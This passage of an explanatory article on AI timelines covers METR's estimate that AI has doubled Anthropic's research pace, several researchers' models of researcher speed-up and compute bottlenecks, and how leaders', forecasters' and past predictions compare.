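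Even a doubling would have surprised many forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz points out that results from Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include the company's unreleased models.

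### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who did not take part in METR's assessment, reasons as follows:

1. Training compute is not growing faster, so the whole gain has to come from better methods. They must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
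2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter about equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough answer is 10 times.

This means each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, which is far more useful than having ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Such reports deserve caution, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had helped when it had slowed them down. In July, Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone plausibly made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He relied on the company's report that engineers were merging eight times as much code, a figure Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the real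 gain.

The square in Cotra's second step depends on giving labour and compute equal weight, but Kwa's model gives labour much less weight. With an exponent of 0.25 for labour, which is within his range, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would take 39 times as much labour. Anthropic's researchers are very unlikely to each do 39 days' work in a day, so either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

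The AI Futures group largely accepted METR's estimates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of such a researcher before 2029 at 50%.

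They reached this date in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, and an extrapolation of how much faster staff say they work gives mid-2028. Keeping only the simulations from their old model that matched METR's estimate gives February 2027. This filtering is reasonable if only the model's settings were wrong. But the model had given that estimate a chance of less than 4%, so its structure may also be wrong, and the remaining simulations could match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed.

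### Will compute be the bottleneck?

Doubling the pace doesn't guarantee that it will double again. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages and says the METR report changed his view of each by a different amount.

| Stage | Evidence from METR's report | Davidson's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Better models supply more research labour | Labour rose a lot for only about two years' worth of progress on the index | Much stronger than he thought |
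| More labour produces more research | Progress doubled while growth in training compute did not speed up | Slightly stronger |
| More research produces better models | Some of the acceleration came from factors other than AI | A bit stronger |

The case for a compute bottleneck in the second stage is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If experiments take up a quarter of a project's time, AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only four times as fast. A company could also run out of experiments worth doing at the scale it can afford, because some methods work only in large models.

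Davidson thinks the doubling counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. It doesn't test the milder view that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace, because Anthropic hasn't reached such a cap. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

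Whether progress keeps accelerating without more compute depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 30% less time, five doublings take 17 months. If each takes 20% longer, five doublings take 45 months. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's median estimate, counting only improvements in research taste, was that each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of its simulations, the doublings got shorter.

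Davidson now considers an accelerating loop more likely than before, but thinks it could still go either way. Even without one, automating AI research would make progress much faster than it is today.

### What company leaders and forecasters expect

The heads of the AI companies give some of the earliest dates. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* collects their statements. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that powerful AI was two to three years away. A year later he said that AI could be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential continued. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind changed his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to "only a few years out" in June 2026. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and by July 2026 he was talking as if the singularity had begun.

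These people see results from unreleased models, which mattered a lot in METR's assessment. They also need investors to fund the next data centre. A forecast of "a few years" is convenient for this purpose because repeating it pushes the deadline later.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, thinks the company leaders are too optimistic but considers AGI by 2030 a serious possibility. It expects pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better scaffolds to keep improving models until at least 2028. Spending and the research workforce can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so it argues that either AI will be good enough by then to sustain its own progress or progress will slow significantly. It puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

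The argument is a good reason to watch the next few years closely, but the two outcomes could overlap. In the earlier example with flat spending on chips, time horizons still grew 22-fold to 60-fold in three years, so AGI could arrive during a slowdown.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. Both dates are conditional on AI reaching this milestone by the end of the century.

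| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI replaces all human AI researchers | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Kwa's model | February 2026 | AI can do over 99% of AI research | median 2032 |
| 80,000 Hours | October 2026 | AI beats people at almost all cognitive tasks | over 50% by 2035 |
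| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2047 |
| Experts on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | median 2050 |

### Definitions or evidence?

The forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. An AI could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still be poor at teaching or managing a hospital, so it makes sense to expect the first milestone in the table before the last.

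Different definitions can't explain the whole gap, though. Lifland and colleagues' second milestone requires AI better than the top experts, which in most fields is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet their date is about twenty years earlier than the panel's. The panel's milestone is stricter in covering "every" occupation, since a single occupation where AI lags could delay it for years, but two decades would be a long delay.

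Most of that gap must therefore come from how people interpret the evidence. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to supply whatever current models lack. Someone who expects 2047 presumably doubts this, or doubts that progress on tasks with quick, clear feedback will carry over to work without such feedback. The panel also answered before the summer and autumn of 2026, so a new poll might give earlier dates. If it didn't, that would show that people disagree about what the trends mean rather than how fast they are rising.

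A 2023 survey of AI academics is a reason to be cautious about all such polls. According to the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through.

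### How past forecasts have done

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the brain's computing power. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Shane Legg gave it a 50% chance by 2028. Those two dates look far more plausible now than they did for most of the intervening years. The AI Futures Project considers this a surprisingly good record, but people tend to remember old forecasts that look good now.

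Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too cautious. Yann LeCun said in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it, but GPT-4 could soon answer a question about this easily. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours article's author forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI had saturated the benchmark by September 2026. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was also too low.

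AI 2027, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Yet they and their colleagues now say that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario may have overestimated benchmark scores but underestimated how useful a given score would be in a laboratory. Alternatively, METR's figure may be too high.

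Forecasters also react strongly to recent news. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasts shortened after the first reasoning models and then lengthened during 2025, when training on maths and code didn't make agents reliable at tasks such as booking a flight. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The faster extrapolation now gives spring 2028, only a few months later.

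The AI Futures group lengthened its forecasts by several years in December 2025, after correcting a flaw in its model, and reversed most of that change within eleven months, after learning of METR's findings. It had good reasons for both changes. But a careful forecast can't be reliable to within a year if one report from one company can move it by more than that.
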